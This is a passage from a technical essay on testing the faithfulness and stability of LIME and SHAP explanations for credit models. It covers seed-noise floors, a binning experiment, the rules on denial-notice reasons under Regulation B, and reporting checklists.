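The score separates the explainers that draw random samples from those that don't. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the row, which should make it more stable, but its score is thousands of times higher than the gradient's. Assuming the logarithms are natural, the explanations from LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad on the synthetic data changed 8% to 15% as much as random numbers would. A logistic regression is far too smooth for a change of 0.00001 to have that effect. Agarwal and colleagues set each explainer's seed to 0, but if the software sets it only once at the start, each neighbour still gets new draws.

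Maximum scores also rise with the number of neighbours. Suppose the original row's explanation is precise, the real change is zero, and one attribution has normally distributed rerun noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest change is then typically 0.013 with 3 neighbours, 0.021 with 20, 0.025 with 50 and 0.027 with 100. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* used 3 neighbours, Pereira and colleagues used 20 for the sensitivity figures mentioned earlier, Yeh and colleagues used 50, and OpenXAI used 100. An average over neighbours doesn't rise with their number, but it still includes the noise.

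Conti and colleagues found that SHAP gave the same explanation on every rerun for two tables. When reruns agree, any difference between the explanations of neighbouring rows comes from the input, but a tester can't assume they agree without rerunning the explainer.

### A seed-noise floor and shared draws

The simplest remedy is to measure the noise by explaining the unchanged row several times with different seeds and calculating the same score from those runs. This score is the seed-noise floor. A change to the input has a visible effect only if its score is clearly above the floor. If the score is an average squared change, the tester can subtract the floor from it. For example, if the root-mean-square difference between explanations is 0.06 for neighbouring rows and 0.05 for reruns, the real change is about $\sqrt{0.06^2-0.05^2}=0.033$. If the score is a maximum over 50 neighbours, the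 floor should be the maximum over 50 reruns.

The same control helps when something other than the input changes, such as the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares explanations of different classifiers and reports a variance of 0.007 between KernelSHAP reruns on one model and 0.145 between models.

The other remedy is to use the same random draws for both rows, so that most of the noise cancels. In the earlier two-feature example, the attribution of $x_1$ is $0.30(x_1-\bar z_1)$, where $\bar z_1$ is the feature's average in the background data. Moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0.99 lowers the attribution by 0.003. If each explanation uses its own set of 100 background rows, the difference between the two attributions has a standard deviation of 0.021, seven times the real change. If both use the same set, the difference is exactly 0.003.

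Using the same random draws to explain both rows leaves out some of the variation an applicant would see, because someone who applies again next month will probably get new draws. If the classifier has interactions, the difference between the two explanations also depends on which draws the rows share, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds.

With shared draws, default LIME gives practically the same explanation for two neighbours in the same bins, whatever the classifier does between them. This is because its artificial rows don't depend on the instance, apart from the instance itself, and its coding depends only on the instance's bins. Two neighbours on either side of a bin edge, however, can get very different explanations even if the classifier's score barely changes. Suppose the score is $0.4u$ and $u$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. By the wide-kernel formula, LIME's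 coefficient is −0.067 when $u$ is 0.499 and +0.067 when it is 0.501. The score is smooth, so this jump comes from the explainer. The coefficient's label also changes, from the second quartile to the third, but a stability score uses only the number.

### Rounded ages and a frozen forest

Patel used both remedies to study a common step in data preparation, grouping a numeric column into bins. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on the Adult census table, then kept it fixed and replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of its bin. The six conditions used 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bins, ages moved by 6.4 years on average, which is not a small change, and equal-width binning replaced every age under about 41 with 29.

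Patel explained the same 120 test rows in every condition, with three KernelSHAP runs and five LIME runs per row. KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows. LIME used 5,000 artificial rows, with its built-in binning turned off because it would otherwise have binned age in the control condition too. For each row and run, Patel used the same seed for the original and binned versions. Patel calculated the floor from pairs of runs with different seeds on the original ages. The table gives the median change in age's attribution and the ratio of that change to the floor.

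| Age bins | KernelSHAP change | Ratio to floor | LIME change | Ratio to floor | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
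| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six conditions. LIME's exceeded its floor in two, both of which used only three bins. Without the floor for comparison, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of binning. The raw changes are not comparable between the explainers, because KernelSHAP's are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes. When Patel expressed age's attribution as a share of the total, KernelSHAP's change was 3 to 14 times LIME's, and LIME's change still exceeded its floor in only one condition.

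Binning had little effect on the feature rankings. The median overlap between the top-three lists was 100% in every condition, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than binning did, with a correlation of 0.944 between reruns. The sizes of the SHAP values were less stable. In 45% to 94% of rows, depending on the condition, the change in age's SHAP value was larger than 95% of the differences between reruns, while the predicted class stayed the same.

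The usual quality checks did not detect this. The forest's AUC on the full test set fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and LIME's median $R^2$ stayed near 0.545 in every condition.

### What the comparison with the floor can show

Binning age also changes the input that the forest receives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the explainer. Patel proves this for KernelSHAP. If $q$ is the rounding step, $f\circ q$ is the forest with rounding in front of it and $B$ is the background data, then

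$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q;\,x,\,B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f;\,q(x),\,q(B)).$$

This holds because KernelSHAP builds its rows by taking each column from either the instance or a background row, and rounding one column before that step gives the same result as rounding it afterward. In effect, KernelSHAP explained a person of a different age against a population with different ages. Its SHAP values must add up to the new gap between the score and the background average, so some of the change in them was necessary. Across rows, the change in age's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the predicted probability.

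The equality fails for LIME, which draws its artificial rows with unrounded ages and fits a straight line to a score that now changes in steps. The line may average out the steps, the surrogate's intercept can absorb a change in the overall score, or variation between runs may hide a real effect. Patel couldn't separate these possibilities and suggests repeating the test with narrower kernels. If averaging is the reason, the effect should appear once LIME's neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

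Patel acknowledges that the comparison with the floor is also uneven, because the binned and original versions share their random draws and the reruns don't. A ratio below 1 means that a user couldn't distinguish the effect of binning from a rerun, but binning may still have had an effect. With a shared seed, an unchanged input would give a difference of zero, so a better test for a small effect is whether the difference has the same sign and a similar size under many seeds.

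The counts of six and two also depend on the sampling budget. With 20,000 artificial rows instead of 5,000, LIME's floor would be roughly half as high. If the changes from binning stayed the same, LIME would then exceed the floor in four conditions. KernelSHAP's floor seems to reflect only the choice of coalitions, with the same 40 background rows used in every run. If age's attribution had a standard deviation of 0.05 across background rows, two runs with newly drawn backgrounds would typically differ by about 0.0075, which is larger than five of the six changes in the table.

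The experiment covers one column, one table and one type of classifier, so the ratios may not hold for others. Changing a column that the classifier ignores isolates the explainer more cleanly, because the correct slopes and marginal Shapley values stay exactly the same. Any movement beyond the floor then comes from the explainer.

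## Putting the tests together in one evaluation

An evaluation of one explainer needs several of these tests, and the tester should decide what the explanation is supposed to show before looking at any scores. Velmurugan and colleagues drew 20 evaluation criteria from 65 papers on tabular explanations. In their example, a company asks whether a prediction needs features outside the explanation and whether the same prediction is possible without a given feature, two questions that need separate tests.

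For one trained classifier and one table, the evaluation can go as follows:

1. Write down in one sentence what users will take the explanation to mean.
2. Save the classifier and fix the score's scale, the replacement rule, the sample sizes and the software versions. Calculate the target value precisely for a few rows.
3. Draw the rows to explain from the people who will actually receive explanations.
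4. Explain each row several times with new random draws, changing nothing else.
5. Choose a faithfulness test that matches the claim, try it on a classifier with known attributions, and run it on artificial rows that the explainer did not use.
6. Score random explanations on the same test and measure the seed-noise floor.
7. Report the spread between rows as well as the averages, with every setting.

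Patel put the metrics, thresholds and seeds in a configuration file before examining the final results. Patel also recorded a digital fingerprint of every tree in the forest and checked at the end that none had changed. With SHAP, checking the sum of the attributions can also reveal a changed output. Hwang and colleagues found that the sum of the attributions and the background average differed by up to 0.216 between separate sets of runs for a neural network on Give Me Some Credit.

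### What a credit denial notice claims

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors in that system. It must include every principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The notice can say "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

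The notice requirement remains in force despite recent changes to related rules. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that this left the underlying law and commentary unchanged. A further rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it abolished the "effects test" for lending practices with unequal results, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. Two organizations challenged the rollback in court in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

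From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). This gives those banks a stronger reason to test what correcting a single entry would do.

An explanation can be faithful even if the decision it explains is unfair. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A denial notice that correctly names rental history as a reason would still pass a faithfulness test.

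### Which test choices the rules settle

The commentary limits the reasons to factors actually scored, which is a good argument against conditional replacement, because that method can assign importance to a column the classifier doesn't use. The commentary doesn't address the order of the reasons, so a consistency test should compare the sets of reasons rather than their ranking. The tester should first group columns that lead to the same stated reason, because swapping one measure of credit history for another doesn't change the notice.

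The commentary accepts two comparison points. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. On a scorecard that simply adds up points, Shapley values with marginal replacement reproduce both methods exactly. If $s_j$ is the contribution of factor $j$ to the log-odds of default, then

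$$\phi_j=s_j(x_j)-\text{average of } s_j \text{ over the background rows},$$

so the choice of background rows determines which method the lender is using. The main reason can depend on it:

| Contribution to log-odds of default | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution against barely approved applicants | 0.4 | 1.1 |
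| Attribution against all applicants | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Either notice would be acceptable, but a tester using the other background would mark it wrong. Shanklin and colleagues favor a comparison point near the cut-off because the notice should explain why the bank refused the application rather than approved it, and should help the applicant qualify.

The commentary doesn't cover joint effects. A classifier with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so neither of the two methods applies directly. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar", but this is hard to check when the results of those two methods can't be calculated.

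### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure groups related columns into factors and compares the applicant with one approved reference profile. It then calculates each factor's baseline Shapley (B-Shap) value on the log-odds scale, using the reference profile's values for absent factors, and names the factors with the largest values.

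Grouping also keeps the computation small. Eight factors form 256 coalitions, and with a single reference profile each coalition needs one classifier evaluation. The calculation uses no random draws, so a rerun would give the same result. The bank would learn more from changing the reference profile. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses the favorable 75th percentile of every predictor, which may describe no real applicant and is probably well inside the approved region. Their procedure also allows the reference to be the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' argument better.

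The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| | Short history | High credit use | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Shap value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
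| Drop if only this factor changes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use entry was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than changing either listed factor. A notice with four reasons would include credit use here, but the same problem would return if the applicant had more factors. Scoring each factor by changing it alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would get a score of zero.

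Shanklin and colleagues also show that the procedure's notice always has the highest possible score on a version of faithfulness correlation that draws coalitions using the Shapley weights. A bank that evaluated the procedure with that test would be checking the calculation against itself.

A more informative test is to change each factor alone for every refused applicant and count how many notices omit the factor whose change causes the largest drop. The bank would still have to decide whether such an omission breaks the rule, but it would know how often these omissions occur.

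### The unit is the applicant

Suppose a bank explains each of 200 refusals five times. Each applicant then has ten pairs of runs to compare, which gives 2,000 comparisons but only 200 independent units. If the leading feature differs in 43% of comparisons, treating all 2,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The real margin could be as large as 6.9 points if an applicant's ten pairs tend to agree or disagree together.

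A cluster bootstrap handles this by drawing 200 applicants with replacement, keeping all of each applicant's runs together, and recalculating the result. Patel repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results can serve as a confidence interval. The bootstrap assumes that the applicants' errors are independent, which isn't true if all the applicants share the same background rows. The tester should therefore draw a separate background for each applicant and run. If the bank uses one fixed set in practice, the tester should instead use a fixed set and repeat the evaluation with several alternatives.

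To compare two explainers, Patel reduced each row to the median over its runs and used a paired test on these medians. Running several such tests requires a correction, because with 20 independent tests at the 5% level there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Patel used Holm's method, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first passes, although three of the four are below 0.05.

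The sample should consist of refused applicants, since they receive the notices. It makes sense to include extra applicants close to the cut-off and others far from it, then weight the results back to the real proportions. With 200 applicants, a failure rate of about 10% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. If the bank finds no failures among 200 randomly drawn applicants, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

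### Dividing a fixed budget

One KernelSHAP explanation with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows needs $1{,}024\times100=102{,}400$ classifier evaluations. The bank's 1,000 explanations therefore need about 102 million evaluations, which would take a little under three hours at the speed of Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

If the budget allows $T$ explanations, the tester can spread them over many applicants or repeat them for a few. With $N$ applicants and $R$ runs each, the standard error of an average faithfulness score is

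$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/R}{N}},\qquad NR=T,$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between applicants and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between runs. The table assumes 1,000 explanations, $\sigma_b=0.30$ and $\sigma_w=0.10$. The last column is the typical error in estimating how much one applicant's attribution varies between runs.

| Applicants × runs | Standard error of average faithfulness | Error in one applicant's run-to-run standard deviation |
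|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.010 | Cannot estimate |
| 500 × 2 | 0.014 | 60% |
| 200 × 5 | 0.021 | 35% |
| 50 × 20 | 0.043 | 16% |

Adding applicants always improves an estimate of average faithfulness more than adding runs does. Estimating average consistency requires at least two runs per applicant, but more than a few rarely help. Many runs are useful only for describing individual cases, so a mixed design is often best, such as two runs each for 400 applicants and 20 runs each for another ten.

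The test should use the same numbers of coalitions and background rows that the bank will use in practice. Smaller numbers would let the tester include more applicants for the same amount of computation, but the results would describe an explainer that nobody plans to use. If the bank is still choosing these numbers, the best split of a fixed number of evaluations makes the standard errors from the background and the coalitions equal. In the earlier example, where those errors were 0.015 and 0.010, that means moving from 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions to 150 rows and about 683 coalitions. The total standard error falls only from 0.0180 to 0.0173, so an exact balance isn't worth much effort. With ten or fewer factors, 1,024 coalitions are enough to include every possible one, so any extra evaluations should go to more background rows.

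Computing the target value takes many model evaluations, but the tester needs it for only a few applicants. With ten factors and 5,000 background rows, 20 applicants need another 102 million evaluations, and the remaining noise is about a seventh of that in a single run. The faithfulness test needs far fewer evaluations. Replacing each of ten factors with values from 1,000 new rows takes 10,000 evaluations per applicant, or 2 million for 200 applicants. Adding random explanations to a correlation test requires no more evaluations, because the tester can reuse the same score drops for every explanation.

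### Faithful but inconsistent, or the reverse

Comparing repeated attributions with the target value shows whether an explainer is noisy, biased or both. Suppose the attribution for debt has a standard deviation of 0.02 over five runs, so the average has a standard error of 0.009. If the average is 0.03 from the target, noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If it is 0.01 away, the tester needs more runs to tell whether the explainer is biased.

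An explainer that is right on average but inconsistent between runs needs more samples. Fixing the seed would only hide the inconsistency. When KernelSHAP covers every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 separate background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500. If two features still swap places with more samples, their target values are probably close, and it is more honest to treat them as tied. A notice has room for up to four reasons, so a bank can often name both.

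Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs, though they call this rule illustrative. Five runs provide little evidence about one applicant. A feature that reaches the top three half the time would have a 19% chance of passing. With 20 runs and a requirement of 16, that chance falls to 0.6%.

More samples won't help an explainer that is consistent but wrong. Sarpong and Commey give an order of checks for two methods that disagree, and it also works for an explainer that disagrees with its target:

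1. Check that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their replacement rules and background data.
3. Measure each one's sampling error against a calculation with a larger budget.
4. Treat the disagreement as real only if all of these match.

The second check would detect a condensed background. The bank should then change the settings or, if it prefers to keep them, change what it says the explanation means.

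Sarpong and Commey also recommend a randomization check, which works for any explainer. The tester trains a second classifier on the same table with the labels shuffled, then explains its predictions for the same rows. The attributions should change a lot, so a constant explanation would fail.

If a bank has to choose between a noisy explainer and a biased one before it can fix either, the noisy one is usually better, because the bank can reduce the noise by drawing more samples. Bias affects similar applicants in the same way every time, and rerunning the explainer won't reveal it. But the biased explainer can be the better choice if its error is small enough. For an applicant who gets a single explanation, a constant error of 0.01 does less harm than random errors of 0.03.

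### Defaults that change the result

| Default or hidden behavior | Effect | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| LIME bins continuous features | Coefficients compare quartiles instead of giving slopes | Choose binning to suit the claim |
| KernelSHAP selects features | Some attributions become exactly 0, creating ties | Set `l1_reg=0` if there are enough coalitions |
| The coalition seed may have no effect | "Fixed" runs still vary | Run the same seed twice and compare |
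| Sorting functions break ties in different ways | Top-one and top-three results can conflict | Set one rule for ties |
| Cluster centers may lose their weights | The target value changes | Check the background average |

LIME's binning can also make the explainer look better. When Patel turned binning back on, the surrogate's median $R^2$ rose from 0.545 to about 0.62 because the surrogate was fitting bins rather than raw values. The higher $R^2$ is not evidence that the coefficients describe small changes more accurately.

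Patel describes KernelSHAP's default feature selection as using a statistical criterion called AIC, while the SHAP documentation describes a limit of ten features. Setting the option explicitly avoids relying on the default. Patel turned selection off, which was reasonable with 12 features and 1,500 coalitions. With hundreds of features and the same number of coalitions, the regression might be too noisy without feature selection.

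The cluster-center problem comes from Hwang and colleagues' code. KernelSHAP weighted each center by the size of its cluster, while a related explainer, Permutation SHAP, weighted all centers equally. Suppose 90% of borrowers are in a cluster whose center scores 0.1, and the other 10% are in a cluster whose center scores 0.9. The background average is 0.18 with the weights and 0.50 without them, so the two explainers' attributions would add up to different totals.

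### Quantus, OpenXAI and LEAF

Software packages can save work, but they suit different jobs. Quantus is a library of metrics that testers can apply to their own classifiers, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) say in *xai_evals* that it offers a wide range of metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They object that it doesn't measure whether explanations match human intuition, but a faithfulness test doesn't need that measurement.

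OpenXAI provides datasets, trained models and leaderboards as well as metrics, so it is most useful for comparing a new explainer with published ones. Seth and colleagues question how well results from its synthetic data carry over to real settings. A bigger problem for a bank is that OpenXAI treats a logistic regression's coefficients as the correct attributions, which penalizes correct SHAP values.

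Amparore and colleagues' LEAF toolkit is closest to the protocol here because it measures both how similar explanations are between runs and how well they fit the classifier in a neighborhood. Its fit score compares labels, so it is not very informative for a confident refusal when no nearby applicants are approved.

A tester should check a package's formulas before relying on its metric names. Seth and colleagues' package, xai_evals, defines faithfulness as the average of each attribution's size times the size of the change in the score. For the first credit example, the Shapley values (0.30, 0.35, 0.15) score 0.10, and multiplying them by ten raises the score to 1.03. Its "monotonicity" is the share of pairs of neighboring columns whose attributions have the same sign, so any explanation with only positive numbers gets a perfect score. This metric never queries the classifier. Higher sufficiency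 is better according to the package's description, but the formula gives higher values when the selected features preserve less of the score. Testing a package on a correct explanation and a few damaged copies would expose most of these problems in minutes.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items. A bank that used KernelSHAP for its notices might fill it in like this:

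| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, version and training date, log-odds of default |
| Features and display | 40 columns grouped into ten reasons, only those that raise risk |
| Reference data | 100 barely approved applicants, drawn again for each run |
| Replacement rule | Marginal, copying all absent values from one real row |
| Sampling design | All 1,024 coalitions |
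| Guarantees | Attributions add up to the gap from the background average |
| Approximation and seeds | Five runs, all seeds, standard error of each attribution |
| Randomization check | Change in attributions after training on shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Share of notices that omit the largest single-factor drop, and change under small edits |
| Known problems | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so some artificial rows are unrealistic |

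A completed checklist can still mislead. In one example, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit-risk model using TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows and record "exact computation; no sampling error". The computation is exact only for those 1,000 rows. If a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.15 across reference rows, its standard error is about 0.005, which is enough to reorder features with close attributions.

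The same example includes an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise, with no baseline for comparison. The square root of this, 0.11, is the typical error in the predicted change in probability. If the noise usually moves the score by only 0.05, an all-zero explanation would do better, with an infidelity of 0.0025.

The checklist has no item for a random or all-zero baseline, so a bank should add one. It should also add the sentence from step 1 about what the explanation means, the number of applicants and how the bank chose them, and the seed-noise floor next to every measure of change. For individual cases, the bank can attach a table of medians, ranges and selection frequencies like the one for the refused German Credit applicant.
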